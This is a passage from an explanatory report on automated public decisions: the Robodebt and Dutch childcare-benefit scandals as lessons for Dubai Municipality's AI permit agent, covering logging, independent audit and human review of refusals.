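From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, then lawfully claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. The scheme counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and so calculated a debt the student didn't owe. The student then had to disprove it with payslips that could be years old.

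Before automation, staff looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its height, the scheme sent roughly 20,000 letters a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

People could appeal, and some won. From early 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department dropped those people's debts, didn't appeal to the level where rulings became public, and kept sending letters to everyone else for more than two years. Correcting only the appealed case is therefore not enough. If Dubai Municipality agrees that its agent measured one staircase wrongly, it should search for every other refusal with the same error.

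In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. A parent who had made a small mistake, or couldn't prove a small payment, could have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for staff to check, and being a foreign national raised an applicant's risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who checked high-risk cases weren't told why those cases had received high scores. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

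People made the final decisions in the Dutch case, so a rule against "solely" automated decisions would have done little for most of these parents. The courts didn't help much either, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

Neither case closely matches Dubai's. Robodebt was simple arithmetic and the Dutch model only ranked applications, while an AI agent reads documents and chooses its own steps. Both cases involved debts claimed from people with little money, whereas a villa owner or a chair company can usually afford an engineer or a lawyer. Discrimination by nationality, as in the Dutch case, could be harder to spot in Dubai because some services are lawfully open only to Emiratis, so an agent may have a good reason to check a person's nationality.

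Tribunals, journalists, members of parliament and public inquiries exposed the Australian and Dutch errors, and it still took years. Dubai has government auditors but no elected parliament to summon a minister, so it depends more on complaints reaching someone who can act on them.

### The case for uniform, logged decisions

Officials argue that automation will make decisions faster and better. Mariam Al Muhairi, who heads the municipality's permits agency, expects the villa system to make accurate decisions that meet the highest engineering standards. The municipality also expects better data for planning.

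Two human reviewers may read the same clause differently, and an applicant with a friend in the office may get the kinder reading. If the agent records the clause, the measurement and the result, an auditor can search every refusal for the same mistake in an afternoon, which nobody can do with the judgement of 20 engineers. Even Robodebt supports this argument to some extent, because one formula produced the debts and the government could later identify the people affected.

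However, Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still responded differently when someone reworded a request, so uniformity isn't automatic. A log helps only if somebody outside the team that runs the agent reads it. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that departments tell people when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Dubai has met part of this standard for villa permits by announcing the system and what it will check, but the announcement doesn't mention a way to seek review or access for outside experts.

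The published figures also don't show how many refusals were wrong. Khalil's report gives an approval rate and a processing time, which fell from eight days to five. A low number of complaints wouldn't show how many were wrong either. Suppose the municipality gets 10,000 applications and doesn't approve 1,841 of them, in line with the rate for Emiratis' villas. If 5% of those outcomes are mistakes, 92 owners have a good case. If one in ten of them complains, the municipality gets about nine complaints.

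The Dubai Ports Authority, which handles about 44,000 permit transactions a year, may already have a better design. According to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Ports Authority launches AI powered smart permit system*, its software instantly approves requests that meet all the requirements and sends exceptional cases to a person. If "exceptional" includes every request the software would otherwise refuse, no request is refused without a person reviewing it.

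The municipality could do the same for villas. If an engineer spent half an hour on each of those 1,841 applications, the work would take about 920 hours a year, or roughly half of one full-time job. More than 80% of applicants would still get their permits in minutes.
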